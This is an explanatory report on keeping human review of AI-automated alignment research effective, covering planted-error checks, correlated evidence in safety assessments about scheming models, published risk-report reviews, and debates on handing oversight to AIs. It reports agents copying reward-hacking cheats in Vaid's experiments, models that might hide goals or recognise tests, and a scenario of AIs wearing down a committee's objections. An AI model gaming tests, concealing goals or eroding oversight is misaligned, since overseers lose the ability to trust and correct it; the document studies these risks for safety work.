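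Missed planted errors cast doubt on the reviewers, but they should trigger full checking only when the reviewers' usual catch rate makes that many misses unlikely. If reviewers normally catch 90% of obvious errors, for example, they would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time. A rule that responded to every miss would keep reviewers with a 40% catch rate in full checking almost permanently, because they miss most planted errors even in normal times.

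After such a failure, someone outside the review team could recheck a random sample of recent approvals to find out how far back the problem goes. Having the same people check more results in the same way would be of little use. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* describes a similar use of a second inspector in factories. This inspector samples items that the first group has already inspected in full, and the standard has a procedure for "ineffective screening", when the second inspector finds a defect that the first group passed.

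A sudden rise in output is also a reason for caution. The Department of Defense makes steady production a condition of reduced inspection. If a research team doubles its number of agents, the work may change and the reviewers will have less time for each result.

A research team can restore checks without withdrawing all trust. An earlier standard on skipping lots (ISO, 2005) lists in its contents separate procedures for interrupting the arrangement, requalifying for it, and disqualifying a product or supplier. A team could similarly interrupt lighter checking after one unexplained error and end it after several.

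### Slowing the agents to the pace of review

These triggers work only if the team can carry out the extra checks. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, allows continuous sampling only where enough space, equipment and people are nearby to inspect everything when required. A research team that hires just enough reviewers for random checking will have too few when a problem triggers extra checks.

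Suppose agents produce 50 results a week, a full check takes two hours, and one reviewer has 40 hours a week. In the example with perfect checking, she has to check 23% of the results on average, which takes about 23 hours a week. She can still fall behind, because a period of full checking lasts for 87 results on average. Checking that many takes her more than four weeks, during which the agents produce over 200 results, so about 130 are waiting when she finishes.

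If she cleared the queue by skimming, she wouldn't actually have returned to full checking. Yu and colleagues suspected that a growing backlog had led reviewers to spend less time on agents' pull requests on GitHub.

Instead, the team can limit the amount of unreviewed work. If 20 results are waiting, the agents start no new experiments until someone has checked a few. In the example, this would slow the agents to about 20 results a week during full checking and let them return to 50 once reviewers were sampling again. The team could also let the queue grow, as long as nobody builds on the waiting results.

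Either choice has a drawback. Chen and colleagues' agents shared results through a forum, so each could build on what the others had found. When the researchers removed the forum in an experiment on sycophancy, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the drop suggests that agents make slower progress when they can't use one another's results. Holding every result until a person had checked it would have a similar effect. A compromise is to let agents use unreviewed results in exploratory work and require a full check before a result enters a safety assessment.

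Idle agents cost little, but pausing them delays the research, and the developer may also fear that its competitors will not slow down. Agents can use some of the waiting time to make their work easier to check, for instance by repeating a main result from new starting points or testing it on a second model. If that cut a full check from two hours to one, the same reviewer could check 40 results a week instead of 20.

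### Workload limits and rotation

Other professions limit how much checking one person may do. US rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and European airports must generally give baggage screeners a break from X-ray images after about 20 minutes.

There is good evidence that attention can fade in monotonous work. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

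The evidence for a particular limit is weaker. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested professional baggage screeners in 2020 on an hour of simulated screening and found that their performance held up with or without breaks, though breaks made the work less distressing. Trained people doing a varied task may therefore sustain their performance longer than Mackworth's volunteers, but an hour in a simulator provides little evidence about months of routine work.

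Reviewing research is slower and more varied than either task, so a 20-minute limit would make no sense. Since competing work was the bigger problem in the cockpit experiments, a team might do better to set aside whole days for each reviewer only for checking.

Rotation can mean moving a reviewer to other work before her attention fades, or moving the agents' work to a different reviewer. A new reviewer hasn't seen the long run of good results and may question an assumption that her predecessor stopped noticing. But she also knows less about the project and may miss errors that depend on its details. Having both reviewers work on the project for a few weeks would preserve some of that knowledge, provided they check the same results separately before comparing notes.

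A developer can set its own limits by recording how often reviewers catch planted errors at different points in the day. If reviewers catch 60% in their first two checks and 30% in their fifth, the fifth check is a poor use of their time. The comparison needs many planted errors, and reviewers should receive them in random order so that the difficult ones don't all arrive late in the day.

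## Reviewing the overall safety assessment

Reviewers could find every mistake in the individual results and still approve an unsafe system, because combining the results into an overall safety assessment can go wrong even when each one is sound. Every research paper leaves some doubt about its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these doubts are correlated, so several results may turn out to be misleading for the same reason. If so, the papers can't be combined with the simple arithmetic that would work if the doubts were independent.

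### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, such as the "persona selection model", which holds that training picks out one of the many characters a language model can play. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence would think scheming is unlikely, but if the theory is wrong, the real probability could be much higher.

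Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and a scheming model passes 30% of the time. The reviewer starts from even odds, and the model passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is safe, because a safe model is three times as likely to pass. The odds become 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.002%.

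Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and either kind passes each test 90% of the time. The calculation then goes like this:

1. A safe model passes all ten tests with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whether or not the assumption is true.
2. A scheming model could pass all ten although the assumption is true, but this has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0005%.
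3. It could also pass all ten because the assumption is false. This has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5%.
4. From even odds, the chance that the model is scheming is therefore 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 35), or about 9%.

That is more than 5,000 times the figure for independent tests. More papers of the same kind hardly change it:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
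|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

The first few papers nearly rule out scheming if the assumption is true, but no number of papers can rule it out if the assumption is false. The remaining risk therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the assumption is to be false. If that likelihood were 2%, the chance of scheming after ten papers would be about 2%. If it were 30%, the chance of scheming would be 23%. After five papers, a developer would learn more from testing the assumption than from commissioning another 95 papers.

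### Where correlated errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents that run on the same model share its weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. For example, if the reward model scores confident conclusions higher, all the agents may overstate their findings in the same way. Human reviewers also share biases, so they may all approve the same kind of mistake. Papers from different agents and reviewers can still use the same method or assume the same theory.

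Human research has some of these problems, but human researchers are not copies of one person. Agents also produce more papers, so reviewers have more possible connections to look for.

A reviewer can easily find some connections between papers, such as a shared interpretability technique, but will miss others by comparing papers two at a time. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three statements: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these statements are independent, but knowing whether two of them are true determines whether the third is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in a similar way.

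The connections can also change suddenly. The conclusions of several papers may depend on the assumption that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, all those conclusions become unreliable at once, although nobody has made a new mistake.

### How agents influence one another

Agents that work together can also pick up behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. They worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass.

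When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not show whether a submission had been accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

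Correcting the record only partly helped. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if nobody had approved the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

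These experiments concern cheating that the agents' instructions forbade, so they are not direct evidence about honest error. Vaid offers two explanations for why the cheating spread. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission, which they don't need to make an honest mistake. The other is that agents learn a working method from the shared record, and this could apply to honest errors too. An agent that finds an approved but flawed measure of honesty in the record has good reason to use it.

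If honest errors spread this way, reviewers may find the copies hard to recognise. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a reviewer who compared the programs might have taken them for independent solutions.

The effect also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. Starting with a new agent may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated.

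### Why agreement reassures reviewers

A reviewer who has approved ten papers remembers ten separate decisions, each made for good reason. An assumption the papers share may take up one sentence of background in each. She might question it in the first, but by the tenth it is familiar, and nine approved papers seem to support it.

In the worked example, the ten favourable results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because a scheming model would almost never pass all ten tests if the assumption were true. Agreement between the papers shows that the tests give consistent results, but the tests would also agree if they all failed to detect scheming.

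A complacent reviewer relies on surprises to know when to look harder, and papers that share a mistake won't surprise her by contradicting one another. Checking each paper more thoroughly would not help much. She could rerun all ten experiments and get the same results, because nothing in any single paper is wrong. Planted errors would measure how well she finds mistakes inside individual papers, but she could catch every one and still overlook what the papers have in common. The Nimrod safety case had a similar problem, since everyone who prepared it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

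### Listing and mapping assumptions

A team can start by listing what must be true for each result in the assessment to count as evidence. Grouping the results by assumption then shows which ones would all stop counting as evidence if a shared assumption were false. In the example, ten reassuring papers would appear under a single assumption with a 10% chance of being false.

People can list only the assumptions they notice, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections to remain unknown. An agent could help with the list, but one that wrote the papers may take the same things for granted. A different model, or a researcher from another field, is more likely to find what the first team missed.

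A Bayesian network also records how strongly the results depend on each assumption. It is a diagram in which arrows point to each result from the factors that affect it, and each result has a table of probabilities covering every combination of those factors. In the example, each test has arrows from two boxes, one for whether the model is scheming and one for whether the assumption is true, so its table has four entries. Three are 90%, and the fourth, for a scheming model when the assumption is true, is 30%. A computer can work out the 9% from these tables.

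Bowkis and colleagues mention that this technique might help, citing the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. But the tables soon become hard to fill in. A result that depends on scheming and five assumptions needs 64 entries, and researchers would have to guess most of them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say in *Assurance 2.0* that experts can seldom provide such probabilities credibly. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that all of them could give implausible results.

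Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using numbers mainly to explore what would happen if an estimate were wrong. Increasing the doubt about the assumption from 2% to 30% raises the final risk from 2% to 23%, so the team learns that this estimate matters more than any of the test scores.

They also give a simpler rule for a conclusion that depends on several claims. The doubt about the conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims, however the claims are connected. After the ten tests, the reviewer has 18% doubt about the assumption and almost none about what the tests show if the assumption is true. The rule therefore puts the doubt about the conclusion at no more than about 18%. This limit is higher than the exact answer of 9%, but it is far safer to use than 0.002%.

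### Looking for reasons to doubt

Most of *Assurance 2.0* is about finding weaknesses in an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of the difference is

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The measure is close to zero when the evidence is weak. For a single test in the example, it is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5, if the assumption is true, and zero if it is false, because both kinds of model then pass equally often.

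Asking the question in words is often enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an engineer who argues that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures, so the engineer has to show that it passed them in a row. In another example, engineers used the previous version of a system to validate the tool that judges test results. That validation doesn't cover requirements that have changed since. A developer that validated an honesty test on its last model should ask the same question before using the test on its next model.

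Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt the argument. The team searches for defeaters, records each one, and either answers it or changes the system or the argument. Someone has to deliberately accept any doubt that remains. The team can also ask a second group to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

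Writing a countercase could help with complacency because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. A reviewer who has to produce the best argument that ten papers are misleading will probably look for what the papers have in common. But a group could become complacent about countercases too, if it writes one for every model and never changes a decision as a result. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases were when they proposed them.

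The number of doubts a team has resolved is a poor guide to how safe the system is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the team has resolved nine of ten doubts, or "defeaters". The notation does not show how much confidence resolving each one adds, so an assessment could score 9|10 even if the one remaining doubt is about the shared assumption.

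*Assurance 2.0* doesn't settle how much doubt is acceptable either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a claim that monitoring would detect all novel cyberattacks within a day, and finds that developers have to set their own thresholds. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. That is hard to reconcile with an overall safety assessment, which is supposed to be a single calibrated probability. A developer can still use a number, but should publish the main assumptions alongside it and show how the number changes if those assumptions are wrong.

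### Evidence of a different kind

In the example, one more paper that does not rely on the shared assumption can lower the chance of scheming further than ninety more that do. If such a paper is three times as likely to be favourable when the model is safe as when it is scheming, a favourable result lowers the chance of scheming from 9% to about 3%.

The new evidence will usually depend on an assumption of its own. Suppose a second set of ten favourable papers rests on another assumption that also has a 10% chance of being false. A scheming model is likely to pass everything only if both assumptions are false. If they are unrelated, the probability of that is 1%, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1%. If the second is false half the time when the first is, the chance of scheming falls only to about 5%.

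The evidence therefore should not all depend on the same assumption. Tests of behaviour and studies of a model's internals could both mislead if the model recognises when researchers are studying it, even though the two methods look very different. Before ordering new work, a team should name the assumption it is worried about and ask whether the new result would still count as evidence if that assumption were false.

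### Reducing the amount of evidence

A smaller body of evidence has fewer connections to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense the findings of a large body of research into a few new papers. A separate agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The better its predictions, the higher the score for the condensed papers. Human reviewers could then read every paper the assessment uses.

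The score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones. If all the original papers rest on a false theory, new papers that state the theory clearly will help the second agent predict the original conclusions, and will score well. The reviewers might still benefit, because a theory is easier to notice in five papers than in five hundred. If both agents run on the same model, the second may also fill gaps in the new papers that would puzzle a person. Asking some human researchers to make the predictions would test for that.

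It would be simpler to let an agent choose the most important existing papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers would then have to trust its judgement. Suppose 100 papers report independent tests of a scheming model, and about 30 are favourable by chance. An agent that picks the ten clearest demonstrations of safety will show reviewers only favourable papers. It might do this honestly, for instance because it treats the other 70 as failed experiments. Reviewers can guard against this by also reading ten papers chosen at random, about seven of which would be unfavourable.

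Dividing the assessment into small questions does not remove the problem either. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges only a disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate suits arguments in which each step follows logically from the last, but that existing versions cannot properly recombine probabilities that depend on one another. They propose having agents predict sets of related events to test whether they can recombine such probabilities. Researchers could then compare the predictions with what happened, which nobody can safely do for a claim about a dangerous model.

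### How published risk reports combine evidence

Developers already publish assessments that combine many kinds of evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the four general claims behind the verdict:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
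|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agreed |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Agreed |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agreed |

The third claim corresponds to the shared assumption in the worked example. A test that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. Anthropic stated this assumption in its Sabotage Risk Report, writing that it did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. But METR thought the evidence for the third claim did not "convincingly add up", partly because the model might recognise artificial tests. Anthropic also analysed eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster, and METR found that Anthropic's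 arguments about three of them were weaker because they relied on the same set of tests.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is a different kind of evidence, which a developer does not yet have when deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic told METR privately that a test of how well the model could carry out a hidden task had methodological problems and had probably overstated this ability. The correction was mildly reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems elsewhere in the report. METR's recommendations included using several different language models for important reviews and setting aside some tests that developers never use to improve a model.

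Another Anthropic report that month concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in the survey. Employees could choose no answer lower than "<50%" for the probability that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also told them in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, which might have influenced their answers.

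Five employees at first gave answers that implied a greater risk. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest option and one never answered the question directly. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Sixteen colleagues answering the same loaded question also provide less evidence than sixteen independent observers would.

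METR again agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests; it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved a weak argument, and might have accepted the same argument for a later model even if the conclusion was then wrong. The reviews were not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto their publication. METR wants to limit that power to redactions in future.

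Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered more capable models, including Model 2, an internal-use model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. He thought the models probably were not, but pointed out that much of the evidence came from tests that a covert model might recognise. He also objected that ruling out eight foreseen routes to disaster is little evidence against unforeseen ones. The trust that had the authority to request an outside review of the report had not done so.

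Anthropic has become less certain of its own assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 on automated research than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

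Even the wording of a verdict needs checking. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the executive summary described the alignment risk as "low" while the main text described it as "very low". The summary overstated the risk, but a reader who relied on it could not have noticed the mistake.

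## Deciding when human review may end

Under most plans for automating alignment research, people would eventually stop checking the results. Researchers disagree about what a developer should know before that happens and how much an agent's track record should count.

### Leike's aim

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still wants an AI that is about as good at alignment research as the humans who do it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he adds that it should be a model "that we trust more than ourselves" to do the research well. He expects people to be able to judge its work because it would be at roughly human level in a field they know.

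Leike's optimism comes largely from the record of recent models. Claude models improved a lot between May and November 2025 in Anthropic's automated audits, which work much like the Petri tests. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. But they measure behaviour, and a model could behave well in every audit and still misread an experiment.

Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers. He suggests ways to compensate, such as having models replicate their most interesting results many times. A reader replied that closely related models make correlated errors of judgement, and that every part of the work requires judgement, including choosing what to plot. Repeating an experiment would not expose errors that every copy of the model shares.

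### Clymer's conditions

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed more specific conditions in 2025. He says a developer has "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight has little effect on safety. His standard is relative, because the humans whom the agents would replace also make mistakes, leak secrets and grow tired of alarms. In his view, handover improves safety if two conditions hold:

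- **Capability:** the agents are better than those humans at everything the work requires, including noticing where they might be wrong.
- **Trust:** the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will stay at least as safe as human researchers until the work is done.

A track record is important evidence under the capability condition. Clymer imagines researchers working with the agents for months and being wrong so often that they accept the agents as more competent. This works when the researchers can check who was right. On a hard-to-supervise task, an agent that wins every argument may be more persuasive without being more competent.

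A new model also has no history of long projects. Clymer suggests removing a year or two of published research from its training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Such tests are expensive, so he expects developers to run only a few.

He offers four arguments for the trust condition, which a developer could combine:

| Argument | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The agents behave safely in realistic tests, are not faking it, and can keep one another safe as the work gets harder |
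| Automated control | The agents watch one another so closely that several would have to misbehave together to do harm |
| Little left to learn | Supervised agents have already studied the handover so thoroughly that more human work would be unlikely to change the answer |
| Incentives | The agents have as much to gain from good conduct, and as much to lose from bad conduct, as human staff |

Incentives do little about honest errors, because an agent can't confess to an error it doesn't know it made. Agents that watch one another might catch some of these errors, but copies of one model could all miss the same ones. Clymer's alignment argument therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more alike than an agent's failures and a human's.

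The alignment argument also has to cover far more work than any test can. Clymer proposes moving in small steps, with agents correcting small faults before they grow. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a gentle push. He doesn't know whether alignment works this way, but he thinks agents could investigate the question as well as people.

One critic imagined a genuinely kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of an economy and ruins it for lack of the right skills. Clymer replied that developers must establish the agents' skill separately. Protection against honest error therefore depends mostly on the capability condition.

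Other critics asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer would examine how the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence. If it does so as sensibly as the most reasonable people, and isn't deceiving anyone, he would expect its conclusions after long reasoning to be about as good as theirs. But a bias too small to notice in one step could still lead to a wrong conclusion after many steps.

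Under the argument that little is left to learn, human reviewers' last job would be to read parts of the agents' logs, ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection, and, if so, have an agent show them where. Clymer would first test this process by having a separate team insert errors. The process works only if reviewers can check each part of the research separately. Even then, they will ask only about objections that occur to them.

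### Greenblatt's tests

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a fuller handover in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). AIs would do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and deciding strategy. He summarised his requirements in the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario:

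1. The AIs are wise and competent even on open-ended work that is extremely hard to check.
2. They are really trying to do that work well.
3. They are not seeking power for their own ends.

Greenblatt thinks the first two may be bigger obstacles than the third. An AI could fail the first through honest error alone.

He suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgement. They need not be perfect if they are good enough to make each successor more reliable. He would hand over to the weakest AIs that meet this standard, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. He guesses that if the handover starts well, the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over rivals.

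Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, since a scheming AI could behave well only while under test. His tests of capability and alignment include:

- **Comparable fields:** an AI starts from an early stage of a subject such as string theory, without the later results, and people compare its progress with what physicists found.
- **Unpublished research:** an AI tries to reproduce or improve on conceptual safety work that was never in its training data.
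- **Work tests:** researchers give the AI real alignment tasks, starting with smaller ones that they can judge.
- **Traps:** the AI gets an easy chance to score well by doing something it shouldn't.

A large trial run would most closely resemble an actual handover. If the AIs were to have five months after handover and work at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. But people might need years, or at least many months, to check it. Greenblatt considers this the main difficulty.

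He would therefore also study how an AI's behaviour depends on the quality of the supervision it received in training. Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model. Novices grade the first copy's work, graduate students grade the second's, and leading experts grade the third's. The experts then judge all three copies on tasks that novices can't check. If the copy that novices trained does almost as well as the others, the model may also do well on tasks that experts can't check. If it does much worse, the experts' own blind spots have probably affected the copy they trained.

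Greenblatt expects these tests to guide improvements but not to provide high assurance. He thinks they will probably be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for them. A good commercial record wouldn't provide high assurance either. Companies already have strong reasons to fix faults that show up quickly, so the remaining faults would be in long, hard-to-check work.

Developers can also hand over one kind of task at a time. Lee suggests a narrower standard for the near term, when AIs might run behavioural tests or audit code for sabotage. The AI would have to be competent at those tasks and remain reliable in unfamiliar cases of the same kind. A track record is most useful here because the new work resembles past work.

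### Delegating one decision or all of them

The difference between delegating some tasks and delegating everything has a mathematical basis. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a person should let an agent decide for her, considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the problems and options available to it.

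Suppose the agent shares her values and faces the same problems. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, this means that

E(*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*) ≥ *t*

where E is her own expectation. If she learns that the agent gives a model at least a 95% chance of being safe, for example, she must then give it at least 95% too. A well-meaning but overconfident agent fails this condition. If the agent's values may differ from hers, she needs near-perfect alignment as well.

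Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values that are not in the box. If he decided for her and wanted exactly what she wants, he would open it unless he had ruled out the 8, and she would get about 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. If he follows his own interests, she gets only about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. If their interests differed less, his knowledge could make delegation worthwhile.

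An agent's reach can count for or against ending human review. An agent that chooses its own research questions may find better ones than people would, but its record on questions people chose is then a weaker guide to its performance. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides reason as ideal Bayesians, so their results are a benchmark for real agents and reviewers.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

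The AI Futures Project distinguishes two kinds of handover. A developer hands over trust when an AI could do it great harm and safety depends on the AI not choosing to. It hands over decisions when the AI in effect makes them, even if a person still approves each one. Its draft compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has the final say, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would study the vizier.

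A company can be right to trust AIs but wrong to hand them decisions, or the reverse. A charity's board, for example, might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never deceive it, but still reject her because she takes bigger risks than it would like. The AI Futures Project expects companies to trust AIs too early and hand over decisions too late. There could then be a period when AIs are able to seize power while human approval still slows down useful work.

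One commenter suggested "epistemic handoff" as another kind, in which a president makes every decision himself but relies on an AI for all his briefings. This probably best describes a reviewer who approves research after reading an agent's summary, because everything she knows about the result comes from the agent.

Another commenter found "trust handoff" too vague. He argued that a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but we don't usually say that its shareholders have handed over trust. He preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how well designed the checks are. He also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust.

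### Handover without a decision

Clymer expects human influence to decline gradually. In his example, agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person still presses the button to approve deployments. Reviewing each task for one minute would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. In practice, the developer has handed over the research, even though people still formally approve the results.

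Human review can also lapse through experience. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a committee oversees a large group of superhuman AIs. Each time the members object, the AIs patiently explain why the objection is wrong, and the members come to agree. Eventually they stop objecting. That may be reasonable if the AIs were right every time, but nobody decided that the committee should stop checking, and it would now be slow to notice a mistake.

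Several measurements can reveal such a change, though each could also have a harmless explanation:

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend less and less time on each result | Better tools or clearer write-ups have made checking faster | See whether the catch rate on planted errors has held up |
| The catch rate on planted errors falls | The planted errors have become harder | Use errors of the same difficulty as before |
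| Reviewers no longer reject anything | The agents have improved | Have a second team fully recheck a random sample of approvals |

Suppose that in January reviewers spend four hours on each result, catch 60% of planted errors and reject 5% of results. By June they spend 20 minutes, catch 10% and reject nothing. The agents may have improved, but reviewers would now miss most remaining errors. Even if its policy still requires human approval, the developer has handed over most of the checking. It should either restore the checks or show that its agents meet the conditions it would have set for a planned handover.

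The developer could also ask someone to predict the reviewers' decisions from the agents' recommendations alone. If the predictions are always right, even for results with planted errors, human review is no longer affecting the outcome.

### Whether to hand over early

The strongest practical reason for early handover is competition. Greenblatt expects a developer whose people keep making most decisions to fall behind. He told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". He also thinks it could make sense to give up control while there is still a serious chance the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. One reply to the AI Futures Project's draft urged people not to treat such a handover as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

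Before removing human reviewers, a developer should ask what they add to AI review, even if they are slower and less accurate than the AI. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 errors. An AI reviewer catches 80 of them and a human catches only 30, but those 30 include 10 that the AI missed. If both review the work, 10 errors remain. Removing the human would double that to 20, even though she is much the weaker reviewer. If the AI had also caught all 30 of the errors she found, her review would add nothing.

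The main argument against early handover is that a mistake may be impossible to undo. AIs working at 50 times human speed could build successors on a false result before anyone outside noticed. Greenblatt would make the AIs responsible for monitoring the handover and bringing people back if that seemed better. This safeguard helps with problems that the AIs can recognise, but it is much weaker against honest errors, because AIs that believe a false result have no reason to ask for help. People who had been away from the research for months might also struggle to take over again.

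Greenblatt says a rushed handover poses huge risks, and he would much prefer to buy more time for safety work. But he warns that a developer could put off handover while continuing to build more capable AIs, which would be harder to align and oversee. Keeping human review for another year is therefore much more useful if the developer also slows its work on capabilities. If it can't or won't, the delay could leave people reviewing work they understand less and less.

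### Outside checks on the decision

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to judge its own agents ready to work without human review. Outside evaluators would have less at stake, but they have no agreed standard to apply. Researchers told the publication Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

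International promises leave companies a lot of discretion. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" seems to let a company decide for itself whether an agent used only for its own research needs outside testing.

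The proposed SAFE AI Act in the United States would go further. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would require leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". Her wording suggests a focus on public release, and it is unclear from the press release whether the act would cover agents that a company uses only internally.

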